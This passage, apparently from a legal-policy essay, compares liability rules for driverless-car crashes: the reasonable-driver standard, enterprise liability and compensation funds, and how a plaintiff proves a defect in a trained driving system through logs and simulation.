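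The last step holds the manufacturer responsible, because Koopman thinks the law should push manufacturers to build safer driving systems. For the hypothetical taxi, the manufacturer is the developer of the driving policy. The developer could not defend itself by showing that it had trained the policy carefully. Similarly, a taxi company has to pay for a crash caused by an employee's careless driving, even if it hired and trained that employee well.

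Much of existing law would stay the same. The developer could still argue that an injured pedestrian was partly at fault. States would continue to regulate drivers, and the federal government would continue to regulate vehicle equipment. Koopman would keep product liability for what he calls its "more usual role", which presumably includes brake failures. Widen and Koopman have drafted separate rules for when a computer hands control to a human.

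### Judging what the taxi did

Koopman and Widen illustrate their standard with a car whose owner is asleep in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer invited him to do. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. If a human had been driving, the traffic violation would normally be enough to prove a breach of duty. This rule, called negligence per se, allows excuses such as brake failure. Koopman and Widen would apply it to the computer as well.

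A jury could decide that case from the color of the light and the position of the car. To bring a design-defect claim, the pedestrian's family would need an expert to describe a safer policy. Koopman and Widen consider a fault-based claim cheaper and more efficient in "garden-variety" crashes, though they would also keep product liability available. The lower cost could matter most to people with smaller injuries. Waymo's school-bus incidents would also be simple to judge if one of them injured a child, because driving past a stopped bus with its red lights flashing is a violation regardless of how the network produced that behavior.

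Most crashes involve no violation that plain, so the jury has to work out what a careful driver could have done. Suppose the taxi was traveling at 35 mph, or 15.65 meters per second, when the person stepped into the road. Its stopping distance depends on its speed (v), the driver's reaction time (t) and the rate of braking (a):

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

The table applies the formula to three drivers, all braking hard at 7 meters per second squared. The half-second reaction time is an invented figure for a fast automated system.

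| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | 35 mph | 1.5 seconds | 23.5 m | 17.5 m | 41 m |
| Attentive human who had slowed down | 30 mph | 1.5 seconds | 20.1 m | 12.9 m | 33 m |
| Fast automated system | 35 mph | 0.5 seconds | 7.8 m | 17.5 m | 25 m |

If the person was visible from 50 meters away, an attentive human driving at 35 mph would have stopped with 9 meters to spare, so the taxi was negligent. If the person came into view only 35 meters away, the human would have hit them too, at about 20 mph, so failing to stop does not by itself make the taxi negligent. But if the taxi never braked and hit the person at 35 mph, it drove worse than the human would have, and the victim could claim for the additional injury.

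The victim could also argue that a careful driver would not have been going 35 mph on a dim street. From 30 mph, the same driver would have stopped within 33 meters and missed the person. Reasonable driving includes choosing a speed that suits what the driver can see, and jurors would have to decide without a formula whether 35 mph was too fast.

None of this requires explaining the network, but it does require evidence. The taxi's log may record when its sensors first detected the person, which could be earlier or later than a human would have seen them. An expert would have to estimate when a human could have seen someone in that light. The assumed reaction time can also decide the case. At 2.1 seconds instead of 1.5, the human driver would need slightly more than the available 50 meters. Experts already dispute these questions in ordinary crash cases, and they can settle them without retraining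 the policy.

### Nilsson v. General Motors

A motorcyclist brought this kind of claim years before Widen and Koopman proposed their statute. In December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle in San Francisco. The car was driving itself with a safety driver on board. Nilsson sued General Motors the next month. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) thinks Nilsson's complaint was probably the first in an American court to accuse an automated vehicle of driving negligently.

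*Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018), a press release from Nilsson's lawyer, quotes the main allegations. The complaint alleged that the Bolt moved left, that Nilsson rode straight ahead once it had cleared the way, and that the car then "suddenly veered back" and knocked him down. It also alleged that General Motors owed him a duty to have the car obey traffic laws, and breached that duty because the car "drove in such a negligent manner" that it hit him. Casey notes that Nilsson brought no product-liability claim, although most scholars had expected such claims after a crash of this kind.

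Cruise gave a different account in its accident report. The Bolt was moving at 12 mph and had started to change lanes when a minivan slowed and the gap began to close, so the car returned to the center lane. Nilsson had been riding between two lanes, a common practice in California, at about 17 mph and had moved into the space the car was leaving. The police blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it was not safe.

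Even on Cruise's account, jurors could have considered whether a careful driver who gave up on a lane change would have checked that the old lane was still empty. Anyone who drives can form an opinion about that, whereas to prove a design defect under section 2(b), Nilsson would have needed to describe a better way for the software to abandon a lane change. No court ruled on his negligence theory. Law360's *Nilsson v. General Motors LLC* (2018) reports that General Motors had agreed by June 1, 2018, to settle. The case shows how a lawyer can plead negligent driving by a car, but not whether a judge would accept the claim without a new statute.

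Casey believes that investigators already handle such crashes well without reading any code. By his count, 86 accident reports in California involved vehicles in fully automated mode, and the system was at fault in two. The figure warrants caution because the companies testing the cars file these reports themselves.

### Abbott's rule for machines that are safer than people

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would also judge the machine's conduct, but only if its supplier first proved that the machine was, more likely than not, safer on average than a person. Otherwise, the supplier would remain strictly liable. Widen and Koopman would apply the reasonable-driver standard whether or not the supplier could prove this.

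Abbott explains his dividing line with a construction crane. If a worker operating the crane carelessly drops a steel frame on a passerby, the worker is liable for negligence. If a defect in the crane causes the accident, the manufacturer is strictly liable. In his third example, a computer operates the crane and drops the frame after misidentifying the drop-off point. Current law treats this as a product defect too. Abbott thinks it has more in common with the worker's mistake, because the computer was doing the worker's job. He writes that victims care about how a computer acted, not what it was "thinking".

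The supplier's proof concerns accidents overall. In one of Abbott's examples, self-driving cars have fewer collisions in total but hit more white cars, and the owner of a damaged white car would still have to prove negligence. Later evidence can also overturn the proof. In another example, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles, but plaintiffs show that the real figure is one per 50 million. Abbott says that evidence should return Tesla to strict liability.

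This opening requirement removes some of the simplicity that makes a conduct standard attractive. Before the court could consider the red light, statisticians would have to argue over whether the fleet was safer than human drivers, and which drivers and roads made a fair comparison. Abbott accepts that the proof could be complex, but he thinks adversarial trials are well suited to resolving such disputes.

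Abbott's main purpose is to speed up automation. He reasons that a manufacturer facing strict liability carries a heavier burden than the careless human its machine replaces, which discourages safer technology. But design-defect claims already work much like negligence claims, and Casey calls "strict" products liability a "zombie regime". Suppliers would therefore gain less from Abbott's rule than he suggests. They would gain most where a plaintiff can still win under the consumer-expectations test alone.

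Abbott's more radical proposal is to judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place. Someone who chose to drive might then be liable despite their best efforts. Eventually, he would also hold computers to the standard of other computers.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The United Kingdom has put a human benchmark into legislation, but for a different purpose. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase echoes Britain's test for careless driving, which compares the accused with a competent and careful driver.

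This standard helps determine which vehicles the government will authorize to drive themselves, but it doesn't decide who pays after a crash. That depends on an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that the Act makes the insurer strictly liable for damage an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi in London would therefore not have to prove that the taxi drove badly. The quality of its driving might still matter if the insurer sued the manufacturer.

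The Act became law in May 2024, but the government is introducing it in stages. Under the timetable it announced in June 2025, pilot taxi and bus services could begin in spring 2026, and the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027.

### Waymo's model driver and the Santa Monica crash

Applying an attentive-driver standard requires specifying how quickly that driver reacts. Waymo has built a computer model to do this, called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". For each situation, the model estimates when a driver who never looked away would have realized that another road user was doing something unexpected, then simulates that driver's braking or steering. In 2022 Waymo reported on simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The model driver avoided 62.5 percent of them, and Waymo's own system avoided 75 percent. The model therefore sets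 a higher standard than the drivers in the original crashes met.

Waymo used the model in public after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the collision in a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The empty car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, at about 8:30 a.m. It was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a stretch limited to 15 mph. Five cars were waiting in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right side. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

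In an account published five days after the crash, Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed and the braking but gives no impact speed or comparison with a human driver. As of March, the agency had not determined the probable cause.

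If Waymo's figures are right, its car did better than the model driver and would not have been negligent in how it reacted. But the comparison is sensitive to small changes in when braking begins. If the car and the modeled human both braked at 7 meters per second squared, starting about 0.3 seconds apart would explain the entire gap between 6 and 14 mph. An expert for the child would ask how the model determines when the human starts braking, and would point out that Waymo built the model itself.

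A larger problem is that the calculation compares reactions from the same starting speed. A careful parent driving past a school at drop-off time, with a line of stopped cars hiding the far side of the street, might have been going slower. Braking from 12 mph takes half the distance of braking from 17 mph. The legal standard covers the whole approach, including the choice of speed, so a model of reactions to a sudden conflict can supply only part of the answer.

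### Errors that people do not make

Trained systems fail in ways that would baffle a human driver, such as braking hard for a shadow, but many of these failures are still easy to judge against a human standard. Dickinson's truck mistook stopped cars for background and accelerated into a traffic jam. An attentive person would not have done that, so the truck was negligent. The jury doesn't need to understand the mistake to see that a careful driver would have avoided it.

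The standard works less well when the strange behavior leads someone else to make the final error. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that get rear-ended twice as often as human-driven vehicles. In each crash the blame falls on the driver behind, who should have left more room. A court that judges these crashes one at a time could miss the pattern, unless a victim's lawyer gets the logs and shows that the taxi stopped for no reason.

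Some failures have no human counterpart. Koopman and Widen warn that a power outage or a faulty software update could affect hundreds of identical cars at once. The reasonable-driver test could still apply to each car's driving. But a company, not a driver, decides whether to keep the fleet running or release the update, so ordinary negligence and product law would have to deal with that decision.

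### When machines drive better than people

A human benchmark could also be too lenient. The fast automated system in the stopping-distance table can stop in 25 meters, so it could stop for a person visible 35 meters away. If it failed to, it would still meet the reasonable-driver standard, because an attentive human at the same speed could not have stopped either. The victim might still win a design-defect claim by proposing a version that would have braked in time. This is a good reason to keep both kinds of claim, as Widen and Koopman do.

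Koopman and Widen's standard is also more demanding than it first appears. It requires a computer driver to drive defensively and to anticipate that other people will speed or cross outside a crosswalk. They describe an automated car that turns left in front of a speeding vehicle because it has calculated that the other driver must turn off the road. The other driver keeps going, the automated car stops in the way, and they collide. Although the other driver was speeding, a careful human would probably have waited.

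Courts may raise the standard further without new law. Goudkamp describes how twentieth-century judges demanded far more care from motorists than most drivers take, partly out of sympathy for injured people and partly because they knew insurers would pay. He thinks the result comes close to liability without fault. Judges and juries might be at least as demanding when the defendant is a large technology company. That would protect victims but make the standard less predictable for developers.

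Abbott's solution of comparing computers with other computers would remove the human limit on the standard of care. But jurors have no everyday sense of what a good driving computer can do, so the parties would need experts to compare rival systems, a difficulty the reasonable-driver standard was meant to avoid.

### Carelessness without a mind

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) write in *Mind the Gaps* that negligence, in legal language, means carelessness or inattention, which only human minds are capable of. The term therefore doesn't literally fit a neural network that brakes late. They nevertheless conclude that human and automated drivers should owe the same duty of care. When a machine takes over a person's task, people reasonably expect it to perform at least as safely as the person would have.

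Negligence law has never depended much on the defendant's state of mind. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English appeal court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, which, as Goudkamp points out, a learner could not meet. She may have been concentrating as hard as she could. If a court can find her driving negligent anyway, it can apply the same standard to a computer's driving.

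The objection is stronger outside ordinary compensation claims. Koopman and Widen want the standards of both tort and criminal law to apply to computer drivers. However, recklessness usually involves knowingly taking a risk, and a conviction for negligent homicide normally requires someone to punish. A manufacturer can pay damages for harm its software causes, but it is much less clear who should answer a criminal charge.

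### Tasks without a settled standard

Driving suits this approach unusually well because states license drivers, legislatures write traffic codes and most jurors have driven for years. Still, the rules leave gaps. Sartor and colleagues translated part of Britain's Highway Code into computer logic so that the same rules could govern human and automated drivers. Rules that use the word "MUST", such as the duty to stop at a stop sign, have a basis in legislation. The researchers found that other rules, such as advice to "take extra care", may need additional rules to stand in for common sense.

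Abbott thinks the approach can extend to any task a person could reasonably do. If software reading a medical scan misses a lung cancer that a physician should have found, its supplier would probably be liable. Medicine has professional standards that could support this comparison. But jurors don't know how a competent radiologist reads a scan, so both sides would again need experts. The reasonable-person standard would still apply, but it would save much less money than expected.

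*Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis of accident law, similarly assumes that robots belong under fault-based rules because they replace the decisions of a reasonable person. That assumption fits a driverless taxi well, but it fits poorly when a system does something no person ever did, such as choosing what millions of people see each hour, because there is no careful human worker to compare it with.

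## The case for enterprise liability

Supporters of enterprise liability argue that a business that profits from an activity should pay for the injuries the activity causes, regardless of fault. They reason that the business can usually do more than anyone else to make the activity safer, and that it can spread the cost of the remaining injuries across its customers. This approach doesn't require a careful human or a safer design for comparison.

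In the taxi case, enterprise liability makes the company pay whether the victim came into view at 50 meters or at 35, while the victim's compensation under a reasonable-driver standard can depend on that distance.

### From exploding bottles to driverless cars

The classic statement of these reasons is a separate opinion in the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded and badly cut her hand. She could not identify any careless act by the bottler. The majority let her win by inferring negligence from the explosion, because sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when people handle them carefully.

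Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been negligent. A manufacturer, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and prevent others from recurring. An injury may ruin the victim, but the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. Traynor also thought juries were in effect already imposing strict liability when they inferred negligence despite strong evidence of care.

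He later wrote the majority opinion in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* credits with establishing these reasons in California law. Both opinions concerned defective products, and the European Union's new product-liability directive still requires a defect. But Traynor's point about insurance applies equally without a defect. An injured pedestrian has the same medical bills whether or not the taxi's design was defective, and the company can insure against both kinds of crash.

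*Machines Without Principals* (2014), by the law professor David Vladeck, argues for strict liability in some driverless-car crashes that involve no provable defect. Vladeck thought ordinary product law could handle any crash that someone could trace to a human mistake. In one of his examples, engineers instruct a car to avoid hitting people if at all possible. When a pedestrian darts out, the car brakes gently and hits her, although it could have swerved. Vladeck argued that she should not have to bear the loss just because nobody can explain the car's choice. He would hold the carmaker and its suppliers jointly responsible.

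Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would not require proof of a defect in any crash of a highly automated vehicle. This avoids the expensive trial that Vladeck's rule might require just to establish that a crash was inexplicable. They would also hold only the vehicle's manufacturer liable, since it can share the cost with its suppliers by contract. They expect design-defect law to work less well as cars come to run similar software and keep learning from the road, because experts will struggle to identify a reasonable alternative design.

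### How Abraham and Rabin's fund would work

Abraham and Rabin call their scheme Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. It resembles workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault and workers give up most of their rights to sue. Congress would have to create it and override conflicting state law. It would begin when a quarter of all registered vehicles in the United States operated at SAE Level 4 or 5, though they call that figure a placeholder. They leave out Level 3 cars to avoid disputes over whether the human or the system caused a crash.

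The fund would pay passengers, pedestrians and other bystanders for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a vehicle, but not for property damage. It could also refuse to pay an owner if it proved that the owner's carelessness, such as failing to install a software update, caused the injury.

A victim would file a claim with the vehicle owner's insurer, which would pass it to the fund. If the fund refused to pay, an administrative judge would decide the dispute, from documents alone where possible. Either decision could greatly affect someone with serious injuries, so Abraham and Rabin propose fairly generous benefits.

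| Loss | What the fund would pay |
|---|---|
| Medical costs | Everything except small charges, such as $25 per office visit |
| Lost earnings | Up to $1 million, adjusted for inflation |
| Pain and similar losses from specified long-term injuries | Up to $500,000, according to a schedule |
| Death | Up to $1 million to the heirs, according to a schedule |

Suppose the taxi victim's $1,000,000 loss consists of $300,000 in medical bills, $500,000 in lost earnings and $200,000 for pain. The fund would pay nearly all of the $800,000 in medical bills and lost earnings. It would pay for pain only if the injury appeared on its schedule, and the schedule, rather than a jury, would set the amount.

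Escola's case shows how much benefit levels matter. She claimed workers' compensation before she sued. According to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, she received $42.60, which did not cover her medical expenses and lost wages. The jury later awarded her $2,900. Abraham and Rabin want their benefit schedule to be substantially more generous than workers' compensation and would let car buyers purchase extra coverage.

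Manufacturers would pay for all this, at first according to their market share. Once the fund had enough data, it would charge each manufacturer according to how often and how badly its vehicles injured people. Without that change, a company with dangerous cars would pay no more than a safer competitor of the same size.

In return, victims would lose the right to sue the manufacturer, operator or suppliers for ordinary damages, even if the brakes had failed. They could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allows it, and sue outsiders such as a hacker who took control of the car. They could presumably also sue a fleet company that neglected maintenance. For people in human-driven cars hit by automated ones, Abraham and Rabin consider keeping ordinary lawsuits, opening the fund to them, or requiring the owners of those cars to buy their own coverage.

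The savings in legal costs might be modest. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1991 RAND study of ordinary car crashes, which estimated that a true no-fault system would cut transaction costs from 33 to 26 percent. The savings could be larger for driverless cars, because litigating a dispute about a neural network costs far more than litigating one about who ran a red light.

The scheme also fits privately owned cars better than taxis. The operator of the invented taxi decides whether to run on badly lit streets, but only the manufacturer would pay into the fund. If the developer is the manufacturer, it could charge the operator more for driving at night, but the operator's incentive would then depend on their contract. *Commuting to Mars*, a published response, calls the scheme sensible for how people use cars today but warns that it could stop working if that changes. Driverless taxis could carry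 many of a city's passengers long before a quarter of the country's registered vehicles drove themselves.

### The employer analogy and the courts

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares a company's responsibility for its AI with an employer's responsibility for its workers, which lawyers call respondeat superior. Lior treats the AI system as the servant and asks who its principal, or employer, is. For the taxi, the principal could be the developer that trained the driving policy, the operator that sends the car out, or both.

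The analogy doesn't fully support enterprise liability, because an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong. Applied strictly, it would make the company pay only when the taxi drove carelessly, much as Widen and Koopman propose. Vladeck had a different doubt, that a machine that sets its own priorities might no longer be anyone's agent. That objection seems weak in the taxi case, since a taxi that brakes late is still doing the job the company gave it.

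Dickinson thinks courts could adopt true strict liability without a new statute, and he calls it a viable path when AI systems physically injure users or bystanders. He also lists other options, including leaving the law unchanged and letting people who cannot prove wrongdoing rely on their own insurance, and he does not press for any of them. Abraham and Rabin object to making car owners insure themselves because it would give manufacturers only a weak and indirect reason to improve safety. Judges could order a company to pay without proof of fault, but only a legislature could set up Abraham and Rabin's fund. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a May 2026 briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that some courts have imposed strict liability but legislatures have not adopted it.

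### Safety research and the number of trips

A court applying a fault rule can penalize a company only for failing to take a precaution that someone has identified. Suppose the taxi fleet causes ten injuries a year that no known precaution would prevent, and those injuries cost $10 million in total. A $2 million research project has an even chance of finding a way to prevent six of them. The project's expected benefit is $3 million in the first year alone, so it is worth doing.

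Under a fault rule, the developer pays for none of these injuries, so preventing them saves it nothing in damages. Finding a way to prevent them might even increase its liability, because a victim could point to the new method as a reasonable alternative design. Under enterprise liability, the developer already pays the $10 million and has a direct financial reason to fund the research. Abraham and Rabin give the example of two cars that crash because one car's communication system fails. They would make the other car's manufacturer pay for injuries to that car's passengers, so that it looks for ways to cope with such failures.

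Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its system. Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* traces this point to a 1980 paper by the economist Steven Shavell. Both negligence and strict liability encourage reasonable care, but only strict liability also makes a company consider whether and how much to engage in the activity. Suppose a late-night taxi trip earns the company $2 but causes an average of $3 in injuries even when the taxi drives well. A court would be unlikely to call the trip negligent, but a company that had to pay for the injuries would raise the fare or cancel the service.

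These predictions come from economic theory, which explains why strict liability should produce more of this research but not how much more. Companies would do some of it under any rule to protect their reputations.

### Shavell's problem with two automated cars

Shavell later found a gap in the incentive argument. According to the abstract of *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks the same as if there were no liability.

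He explains why in his 2019 working paper, using the example of a crash between two automated cars in which travelers A and B each lose $25,000, for a total social cost of $50,000. Under strict liability, the maker of A's car compensates B and recovers the expected cost by charging A a fee for each mile traveled. The maker of B's car likewise compensates A and charges B. Each traveler pays an average of $25,000 in fees per crash but also receives compensation for their own loss, so neither has to consider the full $50,000.

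| Rule | A's own uncompensated loss | A's fee for harm to B | Total cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | None | $25,000 |
| Manufacturer compensates the other traveler | None | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Manufacturer pays the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Shavell would therefore have each manufacturer pay damages to the state. A and B would bear their own losses as well as the fees, which would give them reason to demand safer cars and travel fewer miles. The drawback is that injured people would receive nothing from the manufacturers and would have to rely on their own insurance.

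The model assumes that every car is fully automated and every crash involves exactly two of them. The argument still holds for the invented taxi, because the pedestrian suffers almost the entire loss and the company pays for it. A company that owned both cars in a collision would also bear the full $50,000. But the gap would remain under Abraham and Rabin's fund when two companies' cars collide and each company pays only for its own passengers. The comparison with no liability also assumes that buyers can judge how safe a car is. If they can't, making the manufacturer pay should still improve safety.

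### Which injuries come from the system?

Removing the question of fault makes causation more important. Abraham and Rabin would not compensate a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car, or a cyclist who rode into the back of one that was stopping properly, because they think such injuries do not really arise from the car's operation. The taxi's victim would probably qualify for compensation even at the shorter visibility distance, because a fast automated system could still have stopped. If the person had appeared five meters away, the fund might refuse to pay, and the parties would then argue about something very close to fault.

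Abraham and Rabin reply that these cases should be rare. Because victims could claim only from the fund, nobody would have to decide whether bad brakes or bad software caused a crash. But other disputes would remain, such as whether the fund should pay when a passenger opens a door into a cyclist.

The question is harder for systems other than vehicles. If software misses a tumor on a scan, medical experts would still have to work out how much of the patient's harm came from the missed diagnosis and how much from the disease itself.

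### Would it make safer cars more expensive?

Under enterprise liability, a driverless taxi could carry a larger liability bill than a more dangerous human-driven one, because the human's insurer pays only when the driver was at fault. Suppose human-driven taxis cause $200,000 in injuries per million miles and their drivers are legally responsible for half, so their liability bill is $100,000. A driverless fleet that causes $120,000 in injuries over the same distance is 40 percent safer, but it pays the full $120,000. Higher fares could then push passengers back into human-driven cars.

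*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) describes manufacturers' worries about liability under existing law as justified and as one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. Abraham and Rabin, however, argue that the technology promises such large profits that even their broader rule would do little to slow it. They also expect payments to a fund to be steadier and more predictable than jury verdicts.

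The strength of the objection depends on how much safer driverless cars are. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities. If injury costs fell by the same percentage, the driverless fleet in the example would pay $36,000 per million miles, far less than the human-driven fleet. A system only slightly safer than people would still be at a disadvantage. One solution is Logue's proposal, published by the Cato Institute, to make automakers responsible for crashes involving human-driven vehicles as well.

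### Careless victims

It may seem unfair to make a company pay when a pedestrian was looking at a phone or another driver was drunk. Abraham and Rabin call this concern "powerful" when it involves careless drivers of conventional cars. Their suggested compromise would exclude extreme cases, such as a drunk driver who runs into an automated car that is nearly stopped, but less serious carelessness would not affect the payment.

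Pedestrians already have a strong reason to avoid being hit, and an automated car can sometimes protect them from their own mistakes. Making the company pay in full, even when the pedestrian is at fault, encourages it to develop cars that prevent more of these accidents. A legislature that still found full payment unfair could keep strict liability and reduce awards by the victim's share of fault, although that would bring back some of the disputes the scheme is meant to avoid.

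### Companies that cannot pay

Strict liability does little for a victim if the company is bankrupt. It also deters a company with few assets less, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. It could favor large companies, because small competitors might struggle to buy insurance.

States already require companies to carry insurance. Greenberg Traurig puts the minimum for driverless testing in California, Nevada and Arizona at over $5 million. That would cover the taxi's victim, but perhaps not the victims of a faulty update that caused crashes across a fleet. Abraham and Rabin's fund could offer more protection if it used other manufacturers' contributions to pay a bankrupt company's victims. Vladeck's rule would let victims collect from suppliers instead.

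The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that predictable liability would help small companies because insurers can price it more easily than the risk of an enormous jury verdict. It also cites Walker Smith's observation that people in 1993 expected technologies such as adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable without limits on lawsuits, but manufacturers introduced them anyway. It concedes that a $200 million punitive award could still destroy a small company, and Abraham and Rabin's scheme would leave that risk in place.

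### Do any companies accept responsibility voluntarily?

Changing Lanes reports that Waymo accepts liability for the operation of its driving system and is the legal operator wherever the system runs, including in cities where Uber manages the fleet. This gives an injured person one clear company to pursue. But the newsletter quotes no promise from Waymo to compensate people when its car was not at fault, so the reported commitment falls short of enterprise liability.

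The press reported in 2022 that Mercedes-Benz would accept legal responsibility while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was on. Koopman pointed out in 2023 that the company was accepting responsibility for product defects, which the law already imposed. Mercedes's American subscription terms, quoted in Changing Lanes, however, leave the driver responsible as the "fallback-ready user" and limit the company's liability for claims including negligence and strict liability. A pedestrian who never agreed to the terms would have a good argument that they do not apply. Tesla's manual for its supervised driving system makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and control at all times.

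Changing Lanes proposes that states issue driverless permits only to applicants that accept full responsibility for crashes that happen under the system's control. It found no jurisdiction that had formally adopted this condition. It says the Texas motor vehicle department could do so by rule, without waiting for the legislature.

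## Can an injured person prove what was wrong with a trained system?

Under enterprise liability, a person injured by the taxi would not have to prove that anything was wrong with it. The other claims all require proof of a defect or careless conduct, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Defenders of design-defect law, such as Sharkey and Geistfeld, think existing tests can handle AI. Critics think ordinary claims will fail because trained systems are opaque and experts are expensive, and Abraham and Rabin doubt that experts will find a better design to propose. Nguyen argues that in Australia, where the law already counts software as goods, the test for a defect must be rebuilt before it can deal with AI.

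Courts faced a version of this problem before self-driving cars. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), a Camry had sped up on an Oklahoma exit ramp and crashed, killing a passenger. The plaintiffs' software expert spent months studying Toyota's code and described faults that could have opened the throttle without leaving a physical trace. The jury awarded $3 million even though the plaintiffs had not reconstructed the exact failure. However, few people with minor injuries could have paid for that expert.

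### Logs and internal tests

A driverless taxi's log may record when the sensors first detected the pedestrian, how the software classified the shape, and when it sent the command to brake. An expert can use those times to locate the delay. The weakness is in planning if the software recognized a person 40 meters away but did not brake until 20 meters away, and in perception if it recognized nobody until 20 meters away. An end-to-end system may provide fewer clues because it need not have a separate stage that labels pedestrians.

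In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each time it did, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A lawyer could criticize those design choices. If the wrong labels had been the only problem, the log would have shown them but not why the network produced them.

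A developer's internal tests can help an injured person prove part of the case. A report showing that the policy often missed people at dusk would prove that the developer knew of the risk, though not that the same weakness caused this crash. A report showing no failures would not rule out a weakness, because a policy that fails on average once in 10,000 dusk crossings has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 simulated crossings without a failure.

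In American litigation, a plaintiff can demand relevant records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A judge can order the plaintiff's experts to keep trade secrets confidential. The plaintiff's lawyer should immediately ask the companies to preserve the log so that no one overwrites it. Missing records can lead to a separate dispute, as crash data did in litigation against Tesla.

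### Replaying the crash

In the simplest replay, an expert feeds the recorded sensor data into the released software and checks when it signals the brakes. This works only until the software does something different from what it did in the crash, because a taxi that slowed earlier would have recorded the street from different positions. A full simulation therefore has to generate new sensor data as the car moves. The expert can check the simulation by testing whether the released software hits the simulated pedestrian as it hit the real one. If the taxi stops instead, the simulation has probably missed something, such as how little light a dark coat reflected.

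Once the simulation reproduces the crash, the expert can change one thing at a time. If the taxi stops when the pedestrian wears a light coat, the policy's response depended on contrast. That helps explain the crash but does not identify any mistake by the developer.

Running a different policy through the same scene comes closer to the legal question, but the result is easier to misread. Suppose the developer's next release stops in time. Its engineers may have added dusk scenes, changed the training objective or trained the network for longer. They may also have added this crash to the training data, in which case success in this scene means little. The new output shows that a policy can stop here, but not which earlier choice caused the crash or that the choice was unreasonable. Chance may also explain the difference, because training usually begins from random weights, and two networks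 trained on the same data can react differently to a rare scene.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. An expert might train ten copies of the policy on the original data and ten more on the same data plus extra dusk scenes, changing nothing else. If four of the first ten stop and nine of the second ten do, the extra data probably made the difference. If the results are four and five, chance is a better explanation. Even with the first result, the plaintiff would still have to satisfy the risk-utility test, and few plaintiffs could pay for twenty training runs. Changes outside the model are much cheaper to test because an expert can replay the scene with the original weights instead of retraining.

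When nobody can recreate the crash exactly, an expert can compare error rates across many similar scenes. The table gives invented results for 1,000 variations of the taxi crash, with small changes in light, clothing and walking speed.

| | Modified policy stops | Modified policy hits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Released policy stops** | 932 | 8 | 940 |
| **Released policy hits** | 48 | 12 | 60 |
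| **Total** | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The modified policy prevented 48 of the released policy's 60 collisions, or 80 percent. If the variations fairly represent the real crash, the victim can argue that the change would probably have prevented it. An expert who had only the collision totals, 60 for the released policy and 20 for the modified one, could say only that the change prevented at least 40 of the 60. The scene-by-scene comparison also shows eight new collisions, which the developer would cite against the change. Much of the argument at trial would be about which variations belong in the set.

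Each side in an American case normally pays for its own experts. If this work costs $200,000, a victim with a $1,000,000 loss might go ahead, but someone with a broken wrist and a $30,000 loss could not. Victims can share some of the expense because every taxi in the fleet runs the same policy, unless a settlement or a confidentiality order keeps the first victim's evidence secret. The defenders therefore seem right about severe injuries and coordinated lawsuits, but the critics are probably right about smaller claims brought alone, unless the law lets a victim skip some of the proof.

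### When the crash itself is evidence

Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement, often called the malfunction rule, lets a jury infer a defect that nobody has identified. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and the evidence must allow the jury to conclude that it did not result solely from something else, such as an operator's failure to clean the sensors. A plaintiff who satisfies the rule does not have to propose an alternative design.

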